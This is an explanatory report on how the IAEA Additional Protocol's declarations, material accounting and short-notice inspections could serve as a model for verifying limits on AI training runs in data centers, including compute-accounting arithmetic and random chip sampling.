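# The IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for inspecting AI data centers

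## What the Additional Protocol added and what a data-center inspection would look for

The Additional Protocol is a supplement to a state's inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text in 1997. A state that adopts it tells inspectors more about its nuclear work and lets them into more places, so that they can look for nuclear activities it has not declared.

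Writers on AI governance often use the Protocol as a model. An agreement to limit the training of very powerful AI systems would need someone to check the data centers a government declares and to find out whether there are others. No international body does this today, so every description of such inspections is of a proposal, a draft or an experiment.

### Iraq and the undeclared program

Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material and technology stay in peaceful use. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state files a declaration of what it has and does, and inspectors verify it. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) show in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*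 that inspections were much narrower in practice. On a routine visit, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state had agreed on beforehand, inside facilities the state had declared.

Iraq belonged to the treaty and received inspectors. Its research center at Al Tuwaitha had three declared facilities: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. Elsewhere on the site, partly in buildings next to the ones under inspection, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms that enrichment requires, and ran equipment to enrich it (raise the share of the kind of uranium a bomb needs). Iraq also had larger plants, some unfinished, at undeclared sites around the country. The IAEA uncovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a United Nations Security Council resolution gave it far wider rights in Iraq than the safeguards agreement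 had.

Iraq had no duty to report some of what it kept quiet about. A state had to submit the design of a new facility no later than 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so Iraq could build several large plants without telling the IAEA. It also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim, but the concentrate was not pure enough for most of the reporting rules to apply. The rules did not cover workshops that made parts for enrichment machines, because they handled no uranium. Exporting countries also had no duty to tell the IAEA about the centrifuge components and high-voltage power supplies that their companies sold to Iraq.

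Safeguards specialists explain what went wrong by distinguishing between correct and complete declarations. A declaration is correct if inspectors can account for everything in it, and complete if the state has no nuclear material or activities besides those it declared. Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it, but its declaration was incomplete. The IAEA had always had the duty to check both correctness and completeness, but had put nearly all its effort into correctness.

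The IAEA could go beyond the places it routinely inspected only by requesting a special inspection. But officials had come to see such a request as a confrontation, to be risked only with a compelling case to put before the Board. At least one government suspected the Iraqi site at Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about it without much stronger evidence.

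North Korea soon put the special inspection to the test. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single operation. Samples that inspectors wiped from the equipment pointed to several operations, and American satellite images showed two undeclared structures that looked like stores for radioactive waste. The IAEA asked to see them, North Korea refused, and the IAEA then made the first formal demand in its history for a special inspection without delay. North Korea refused that too. The Board took the matter to the Security Council, which could not compel it to comply. So inspectors had caught a false declaration with the powers they already had, and still could not get through the door. (It helped that the suspect buildings stood at or beside declared ones.)

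### The reform and its three instruments

The IAEA first strengthened safeguards where existing agreements allowed. In 1992 it changed the rules on design information so that it would learn of new facilities much earlier. A broader reform program, Programme 93+2, followed in November 1993, and in 1995 the Board accepted environmental sampling anywhere inspectors already had access. Measures that went beyond the existing agreements required a new one, the Model Additional Protocol. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated it between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997.

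The Additional Protocol widens a state's declaration to cover its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste stores, and every building on a nuclear site. The state must also report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of specialized equipment, the kinds of activity Iraq had been free to leave out.

Complementary access is a visit, usually on one day's notice, to check that nothing is undeclared or to resolve a question about the declaration. It falls between a routine inspection at an agreed measuring point and a special inspection, which had come to look like an accusation.

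Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil, water or air to find traces of nuclear activity. The IAEA first used swipe samples in Iraq, where they proved powerful for detecting undeclared work near the sampling site. The Protocol lets inspectors take samples beyond declared locations, though sampling across a wide area needs separate approval from the Board.

Ten months is quick for a text of this kind, and Rosenthal and colleagues give several reasons. Five years of study and field trials had come first. The United States pushed hard, with support from the top of its government, and Iraq, just defeated in a war, had no influence over the deliberations. The negotiators also compromised by leaving equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses off the reporting lists and dropping an earlier idea of systematically verifying imports and exports. Finally, Rosenthal and colleagues judge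 that the Board could not have approved the text if the nuclear-weapon states had not shown that they would accept at least some of the new measures themselves.

The terms those states accepted vary a great deal. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*, a reference sheet last updated in October 2024, counts 143 protocols in force. The American one covers only civilian facilities and excludes activities with direct national security significance. China's gives inspectors no physical access to any facility and requires little more than reports on its nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons. This matters for any proposal to use the Protocol as a model for AI, because the two governments whose data centers are most important have never been subject to the full version.

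### What happens inside an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with servers that carry AI chips, which are processors designed to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The chips are connected to memory, storage, and a fast network that lets thousands of them work on one job. Power supply and cooling take up much of the site. The operator is the company or state body that runs the data center, and a workload is a job that the chips run.

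Most proposals are designed to control one workload, the training run. An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training, the weights are close to random or come from an earlier model. The chips compute the model's answers to a batch of examples, measure how far those answers fall from the desired ones, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this with further batches for weeks or months. A training run consumes chip time, electricity and data, and produces a file containing the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

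Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, without changing its weights. The same chips can do both training and inference, which makes an inspector's job harder, but the two use the hardware differently. In training, the chips working on one model must keep pooling their corrections to the weights, which keeps the network between them busy. Inference is easier to split into separate requests that small groups of chips can each handle. The distinction has blurred, though, because reinforcement learning, now a common part of training, uses inference to generate many attempts at a task and then strengthens whatever led to the good ones.

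FLOP is the unit in which people count the size of a training run. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. (The abbreviation stands for "floating-point operation", after the format in which computers store such numbers.) The total is easily confused with the speed of a chip, which is in FLOP per second; the two differ as distance differs from speed. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple approximation:

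training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Producing the model's output takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and working out the corrections takes about 4 more. Inference needs only the 2. (In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those count.)

By the formula, training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ per second, and the run lasts about 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days. Twice as many chips would take half as long. An inspector can also use the number of chips, their top speed and the hours they could have run to calculate the most training a site could have done. The inspector cannot tell from this maximum whether the chips were training anything.

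### The rule an inspector would check

Proposals differ over what an AI agreement should restrict. The reference rule here is a simple one that forbids any training run above a set number of FLOP unless the operator declares it. An inspectorate would send inspectors and decide from their findings whether each party is complying.

The nuclear distinction between correctness and completeness applies well to data centers. A declaration is correct if the training run used about as many FLOP as the operator stated and was the run the operator described. A declaration can be incomplete in two ways. An operator might carry out a forbidden run inside a declared data center, perhaps by labeling it inference, much as Iraqi scientists worked a few buildings away from the inspectors at Al Tuwaitha. Or a state might build a data center and never declare it, as Iraq did with its plant at Al Tarmiya. Counting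 chips at known sites helps detect forbidden runs there, but it can't reveal an undeclared site.

The rule has weaknesses that inspection can't fix. FLOP measures the computation used in training, but people worry about capability. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a threshold that catches the right runs one year may miss them a few years later. The threshold also doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one trained with the same amount of computation. But it gives inspectors a number that depends on chips, hours and electricity, which they have some hope of observing. A rule against "dangerous models" would give them far less to check.

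### US-China talks in late 2026

The Additional Protocol extended safeguards agreements based on a 25-year-old model, and the IAEA already had inspectors at work. The United States and China have no comparable agreements or inspectorate for AI, and so far they have mostly agreed to keep talking.

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent described the idea as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and the US kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, though Beijing wanted them reopened. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Both governments then announced the incident channel and a regular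 dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in nearly identical statements (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the Chinese one uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

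The plans for November were a little closer to what an inspector would care about. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on November 10, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would still involve much less access than letting the other country's experts into a data center.

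Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and reports of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a brief item from a news aggregator, says the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi's wish to keep the technology under human control. The one specific commitment came from Bessent, who said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. It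 is hard to see how a data-center inspection could verify the commitment, since the chips' workload would not reveal whether an officer had approved a strike.

None of these announcements provides for inspections, and trust is not obviously growing. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power.

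Researchers have gone further than the governments. On November 24 the Safe AI Forum, which works on international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper on how the two countries might check each other's commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues say some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and think that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

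## Declaring sites, chips and training runs

Article 2 of the Additional Protocol lists what a state has to declare. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains how much detail the agency wants and includes sample forms filled in for an imaginary country, Ruritania. A state sends its first declarations within 180 days of its protocol entering into force and updates most of them by May 15 each year.

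### What a state declares under Article 2

The state provides a map of each nuclear site and describes every building on it, giving each building's size, use and, if they aren't obvious from the use, main contents. Ruritania lists its research center's cafeteria, visitor center and four security gates along with the reactor and fuel laboratory. The declaration covers even ordinary buildings because undeclared work is much easier next to a declared site, where it can draw on the same staff, equipment and services, as it did at Al Tuwaitha. An inspector who knows what each building is for has a chance of noticing one that doesn't fit.

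The state draws the site boundary, so the IAEA recommends that it explain anything odd about the line, such as a change that leaves out a building. In the Ruritanian example, three buildings are no longer on the map because private companies bought them. The new owners call their work highly proprietary but are willing to meet with the IAEA.

A state also declares fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Engineers can develop an enrichment centrifuge to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it. The state describes each project in general terms, with its location, aims and progress. Basic science is exempt. To decide what counts as basic, the IAEA suggests asking whether the research, if it succeeded, would have a direct application related to one of the nuclear processes on the Protocol's list. So the state must report a study of chemical reaction rates if the goal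 is to reprocess spent fuel, but not if the goal is to recover an isotope for hospitals.

This duty is strict only for research that the government funds, authorizes, controls or commissions. For private research, the state has to make "every reasonable effort" to find out about the work, but only in a few sensitive areas such as enrichment and reprocessing.

The state also declares the location and scale of 15 manufacturing activities listed in the Protocol, from making rotor tubes for centrifuges to building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control). Ruritania has a workshop that could make about 200 rotor tubes a year and made 20. The IAEA can compare those numbers with what the small pilot plant the tubes are supposedly for needs, and ask about any extra tubes if the workshop ever runs at full capacity.

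The state reports exports of listed equipment every quarter, with the quantity, the address where the buyer will use it and, where appropriate, serial numbers. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm that the goods arrived. This check is weaker than verifying imports, an abandoned idea that Rosenthal and colleagues trace to IAEA staff. Article 2 also covers uranium mines, the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years, and large stocks of uranium too impure for the older reporting rules, a gap that Iraq used at Al Qaim.

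Much of a declaration's value comes from comparing its parts. If a state makes more centrifuges than its declared plants can use, or imports graphite for a reactor it has not declared, the IAEA has a reason to ask questions before anyone visits a site.

Most of these duties have a plausible counterpart for AI, though no international agreement has adopted one. A state could describe every building on a data-center campus, declare the factories that make AI chips and the specialized memory they need, and report each shipment of chips with serial numbers and a delivery address. The duty to report research would be the hardest to copy. Experiments on a few hundred chips can produce training methods that make a later, larger run far more productive, just as centrifuge designs can be perfected without uranium. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance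 Tool*, warns that if governments only delay large training runs, software improvements will accumulate unused and could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities once a run is allowed. But much of this research happens inside private companies, where Article 2's requirements are weakest. The IAEA's test for basic science would also exempt very little, since most research on how to train models has a direct application.

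### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Ordinary safeguards already require an itemized inventory of the nuclear material itself. The operator of a nuclear facility lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of everything it holds. The IAEA uses these lists to draw up a balance for a fixed period:

unaccounted material = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

Increases are what the facility received or produced, and decreases are what it shipped, used up or discarded. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and has 307 kg at the end. The balance is 300 + 800 − 790 − 307, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have taken the plutonium, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or it may never have existed because a scale read slightly high.

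Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies, but a plant that handles powder or liquid has to measure its material, and every measurement has some error. The balance will therefore almost never be exactly zero, even if nothing has been diverted. The error matters if it is large compared with the amount needed for a bomb.

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and for uranium enriched to less than 20% it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in processing and manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass of a weapon.

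If the errors in the balance follow a bell curve with standard error σ, an inspectorate that accepts a false alarm in one honest year out of 20 has to ignore any gap smaller than about 1.6σ. It will then catch a diversion 95% of the time only if the missing amount is at least about 3.3σ. In the plant above, catching an 8 kg diversion that reliably would require a σ of no more than 2.4 kg, which is only 0.3% of the plutonium that arrives in a year.

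A state that knows the size of the measurement error can remove a little material at a time and pass off each loss as error. The glossary calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The state can also falsify records, borrow material from another facility while inspectors are visiting, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies.

The frequency of inspections also matters. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months starting from low-enriched uranium. These estimates help determine how quickly inspectors have to detect a diversion.

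### A list of chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because each is a separate object with a serial number, whereas a small fraction of a plant's plutonium can be lost in its pipes. A declaration could list every AI chip at a site with its model, serial number, server and position in the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that governments could begin with simple methods right away if they allowed access. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed unnoticed.

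The old tricks would still work to some extent. An operator could borrow chips from another site for the day of the count or fill a server with broken ones. An inspectorate could respond by counting several sites at the same time and by running a short test on the chips instead of just reading their labels.

An accurate count proves that the declared chips are where the operator says they are. It also sets an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done since the previous count, provided that the chips were there all along. But a rack that spent last week training a forbidden model looks exactly like one that spent it answering customers' questions, so a data center could pass every chip count while breaking the rule every day. Nuclear accounting is different because plutonium is itself what the IAEA wants to keep out of weapons. If all of it is still in the vault, nobody has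 made a bomb from it.

Even this modest list may be hard to obtain. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the tools of the IAEA's safeguards department without arguing for or against an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA evaluates a state by combining three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect themselves, and everything else, such as news reports and tips from other governments. Krawec breaks these streams down into 24 tools and looks for an AI counterpart to each, for both model development and computing hardware. Krawec then considers how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to do it, and how long it would take.

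Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail. A public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping records about AI gets a high rating because independent researchers could set it up without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but they would have to agree to disclose more. A hardware inventory, modeled on the nuclear inventory list, gets a low rating. It would cover the chips, the servers around them, memory, storage, networking and cooling.

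The rating is low mainly because a complete inventory needs a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists. The hardware has little to do with it. Krawec considers the idea conceptually sound, and a company that has spent billions on chips presumably knows where they are. The rating mostly describes what could happen in the next year or so without a treaty. A US-Chinese agreement that set up an inspectorate would remove the main obstacle. Krawec also proposes that companies submit their inventories in confidence, as states do with the IAEA, which would probably make them less reluctant to report. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and someone else might weigh the four considerations differently.

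### A log of workloads

To learn what the chips did, an inspectorate needs a log of workloads as well. Scher and Thiergart call the combination "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, someone verifies the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. A chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The balance looks like this:

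unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours − logged chip-hours − idle chip-hours

Inspectors can check a nuclear material balance by weighing the plutonium that remains at the end of the period, but a chip-hour is gone once the hour passes, whether the chip sat idle or was used in secret. Inspectors checking chip-hours therefore depend on records made at the time, and a false log can still balance.

Existing rules for AI require much less than this. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and until January 2025 an American executive order also required companies to report large training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that both systems relied on the companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. The most useful records available now are cloud companies' billing records,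 which include chip type, chip-hours and power used. But each set covers only one provider, and a company that runs its own data centers may not appear in any of them. Meters built into the chips could count FLOP directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough to rely on.

Ordinary logs can also lack a detail that an inspector would need. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a web page about a research cluster, reports 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) The cluster's software records that a job used a GPU but not which model. An inspector couldn't reliably convert those hours into FLOP, because a new chip may perform several times as many calculations in an hour as an old one.

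*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a scheme for a much more thorough log. The scheme is meant to slow AI development by limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. It applies to companies rather than states, but an inspectorate would need much the same records.

Each company would log every workload with its GPU-hours, chip type, time, and the user or account responsible for it. For a research job, the log would also identify the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would record which model ran, how many tokens it processed, and whether the results were later used in training. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, so without that last entry, an operator could log the most compute-intensive part of a training run as ordinary question answering.

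The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware had been idle, including spares, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. About every two weeks it would publish the totals and an estimate of their error, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computation they used.

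In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of a company's computation goes to capabilities research and 7% of its capacity is idle. An auditor would have good reason to look closely at the idle capacity, because at a site with 100,000 chips, 7% is 7,000 chips that nobody expects to produce anything.

Sorting the jobs would cause arguments. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research and that there are many edge cases. A rule about the size of training runs avoids some of these, but someone still has to decide what belongs to a run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats deciding which activities to count as one of the main challenges for any standard, and proposes seven principles meant to make the count practical and hard to game without discouraging responsible work on risks. A company could leave out its failed attempts, the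 computation it spent generating training data with another model, and the training of the older model it started from. Each omission would lower the declared total, perhaps by a lot, even if every entry in the log were true.

Lifland also describes two ways a company could cheat outright in this kind of audit. It can mislead the auditors about the computation they can see, or it can do the forbidden work on chips they can't see. The first corresponds closely to an incorrect declaration and the second to an incomplete one, which is why Lifland wants auditors to verify both the inventory of chips and how the company uses them.

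Larsen and Dean don't believe the basic version of their scheme would work against a company with strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. That figure is an estimate for a system that is still a proposal, so it is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. In the blog post presenting the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had released it relatively quickly because the situation was urgent. The loopholes that worry them most include the use of computing power from outside the company and the misclassification of capabilities research. They think both can happen without anyone explicitly setting out to deceive.

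### How much computation an error can hide

Six percent sounds small, but AI data centers are so large that a small error can conceal a great deal. The following figures are an illustration. A site has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips don't reach their top speed in practice, because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. The share they do reach is called utilization. At 40% utilization, 30 days of work (2,592,000 seconds) come to:

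100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the inspector can't distinguish a utilization of 40% from one of 35%. That difference amounts to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a training run above the European threshold. The operator could declare that all 100,000 chips had worked on a permitted run at 35%, when in fact 87,500 chips had done that run at 40%, which gives the same total, and the other 12,500 had trained a secret model. The chip count and the FLOP of the permitted run would both be correct, and the log would account for every chip-hour.

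The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold plays the same role here as 8 kg of plutonium does in nuclear safeguards. By the same statistics as before, inspectors would need a standard error of about 3% of the site's total compute to have a 95% chance of detecting a hidden run of that size within the month.

Measurements from outside the chips' software are still much less precise. *Flop Around and Find Out* describes an experiment that estimated the FLOP of training runs from the chips' power draw and memory use and the traffic between chips. The median error was 10.4% on runs that were new to the estimator. The author then designed workloads to fool it, as a cheating operator might. The strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. At the imaginary site, an error that large would leave more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month uncounted.

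Dean and Larsen's 6% would be a big improvement. But if it means that 6% of all computation could go unaccounted for, the site could still hide about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month and would pass the European threshold during the second month. A state would divert plutonium in the same way, a little at a time. An inspectorate therefore has to judge an error by how much computation it could hide over the whole length of a secret run, not just in one reporting period.

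A higher threshold would help. Ansari mentions a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because training runs have grown so quickly. The site would need about 16 months to reach that level, or less if the state could combine hidden chips at several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect this to become easier with advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many locations. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

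### Checking chips at random

A balance compares totals, and in the example the totals were fine. The 12,500 chips on the secret run would have been much easier to find by looking at individual chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check a random sample. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would later retrieve the records from some of the chips. A large training run needs many chips, so even a small sample is likely to include a chip from the run.

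If the operator misuses a share f of the chips, and the inspector checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one misused chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose that 1% of the chips are misused and the inspector checks 300. The chance that a single check misses is 0.99, and the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. These 300 checks work about as well for a site with a million chips as for one with 10,000. In the earlier example, with 12,500 hidden chips, the inspector would need only 23 checks to have the same chance of finding one.

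Smaller violations take more work to find. If the operator misuses 0.1% of the chips, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks. But a small group of chips also trains slowly. At the speeds above, 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives the inspector time to return. Suppose those 1,000 chips are 1% of the site's total, and the inspector checks a new random sample of 69 chips each month. Each visit has about a 50% chance of finding a misused chip, and the chance that nine visits in a row find nothing is about 1 in 500.

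These results depend on conditions that a cheating operator would try to undermine. The inspector must choose the chips individually and at random, when it is too late for the operator to change their records. If the operator misuses 1% of the racks and leaves the others alone, checking every chip in four neighboring racks has only about a 4% chance of finding any misuse, even though four racks of about 72 chips hold nearly 300. The inspector can also draw only from chips on the list, so a chip missing from it will never be selected.

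The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognizes misuse every time. If the check works only half the time, inspecting 300 chips gives a 78% chance of finding misuse instead of 95%, and the inspector would need to inspect about 600 to get back to 95%. A chip keeps no trace of earlier work once new data overwrites its memory, so the inspector has to rely on saved records. The inspector also needs a way to test whether those records are genuine, such as rerunning part of a logged job.

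## Short-notice access to a site

Inspectors have to get into the building before they can pick chips at random or read a log. Articles 4 to 8 of the Additional Protocol set the terms for complementary access. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of treaty texts, reprints these articles in full. The kind of place inspectors want to see mostly determines what they may ask for.

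### Where inspectors may go, and why

The IAEA may ask to see any place on a nuclear site, even if it suspects nothing. The same is true of the mines, impure uranium and nuclear waste that a state lists in its declaration. The IAEA chooses which places to visit "on a selective basis", to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. Inspectors may also visit a plant that the state claims to have dismantled, to confirm that it is out of use.

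Everywhere else, the IAEA needs a reason for a visit. It may visit a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, or a laboratory that does fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, only to resolve a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. It may also choose a place the state has never mentioned, but inspectors must first take environmental samples there, and may look around only if the results do not resolve the question. If the state cannot let inspectors into one of these places, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA another way.

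States argued for months over whether the IAEA should need a question or an inconsistency before any visit. As Rosenthal and colleagues recount, Japan, Egypt, Brazil and several others wanted this requirement. Australia, Sweden and others objected because inspectors also had to be able to look for undeclared work next to declared work, which they had missed in Iraq. The compromise treated nuclear sites differently from other places, probably in part because nuclear regulators already controlled the nuclear sites, while the other places mostly belonged to private companies. Brazil also wanted the inconsistency to be "significant", but the committee left that word out so that a state couldn't delay a visit by arguing that the problem was small.

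AI data centers don't fit this compromise well. They are the equivalent of the nuclear site, where inspectors most need to move freely, but most belong to private companies that have never had a resident regulator.

Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Some governments felt that inspectors doing ordinary nuclear accounting had at times made checks without asking whether they were worthwhile, and didn't want this repeated in a much larger number of buildings. Nobody defined the two words, and some delegates couldn't tell them apart. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that complementary access isn't meant to work like material accounting, in which inspectors seek a statistically sound conclusion about every balance. Germany proposed random sampling as one way to choose places. The United States objected that this contradicted the word "selective",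 and the committee dropped the idea.

Copying this clause into an AI agreement would be a mistake, because an operator could plausibly object that checking a new random sample of 69 chips every month is systematic. The IAEA can accept the clause because its regular inspections and material balances continue alongside complementary access, but an AI inspectorate would have no older system to rely on.

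### Notice and the chance to explain

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other place on the site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors plan to do. Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not slow them down.

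The IAEA's first drafts required no notice for inspectors already on a site. Japan and Belgium wanted 24 hours in every case, Algeria wanted 36 and Egypt 48. Much of the worry was practical, since the officials escorting an inspector might not have the key to a building that contains nothing nuclear, and Argentina pointed out that getting into private property can take more than a day. The IAEA's staff replied that if an inspector in a control room asks what is behind a door, it would be unreasonable to make them wait until the next day, though some notice might be fair for a locked building next door that nobody uses every day. The staff also had evidence from field trials, in which inspectors already at a site made 35 requests to see other places on it at very short notice and got in within 15 minutes in 34 cases.

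The Protocol doesn't define "exceptional circumstances", and the IAEA alone decides whether circumstances are exceptional. Japan suggested that a "hot pursuit" would qualify. The IAEA's staff thought this too dramatic and wanted to cover the more ordinary case of an inspector who sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation.

If the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must normally give the state a chance to explain before requesting access. It can request access first if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

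Inspectors could not arrive on a day's notice if they first had to apply for a visa. The Protocol therefore requires a state to issue visas that are valid for at least a year and for repeated entry, within a month of a request. The state has three months to reject an inspector whom the IAEA's Board has approved, so disputes over individual inspectors take place long before a visit.

Older safeguards agreements go further in one respect, because they let the IAEA make some randomly selected routine inspections without notice. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) reports trials of unannounced inspections at fuel plants in the United States and Sweden and at research reactors in Canada and South Africa. According to the American delegation at the negotiations, the IAEA had in practice come to give two hours' notice even of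 these inspections.

### What inspectors may do inside

Article 6 lists what inspectors may do at each kind of place. On a nuclear site, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and attach seals. Where a state has declared uranium or waste, they may also count and measure the material and examine records of where it came from and where it went. In a workshop, they may examine production and shipping records.

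The list for nuclear sites doesn't mention records, presumably because inspectors already audit them during routine inspections. An AI agreement that copied this list would let inspectors see the racks but wouldn't give them the right to examine the log.

Inspectors can use other methods only after the IAEA has shown that they are technically feasible, the Board has agreed to them, and the IAEA has consulted the state. Algeria, Egypt and several others had wanted each state to have a veto. Germany replied that using a method in some countries and not in others would be unacceptable. It explained that the Board would approve a method once, for general use, and that agreement would mean only that the Board had reviewed the method without objection. An AI inspectorate would need a procedure at least this easy, because its methods would probably change every year or two.

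Article 8 allows a state to offer more access than the Protocol requires, or to ask the IAEA to check a particular place. A government falsely accused of hiding a data center could use such a right to clear itself.

### How American law applies the rules

A government's promise to admit inspectors doesn't by itself give them access to a private company's site. In the United States, the main procedural section of the law on such access is section 8122 of title 22 of the US Code, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. Once the IAEA asks for access, the government must notify the owner or operator in writing as soon as possible. If it can't reach anyone, it may post the notice at the location. The notice includes the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the location, what the inspectors will do, when they will start, roughly how long they will stay, and their names. Every visit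 requires a new notice, and everyone on the team must show credentials before entering. If the owner doesn't consent, the government can use a warrant, which may limit what the inspectors do.

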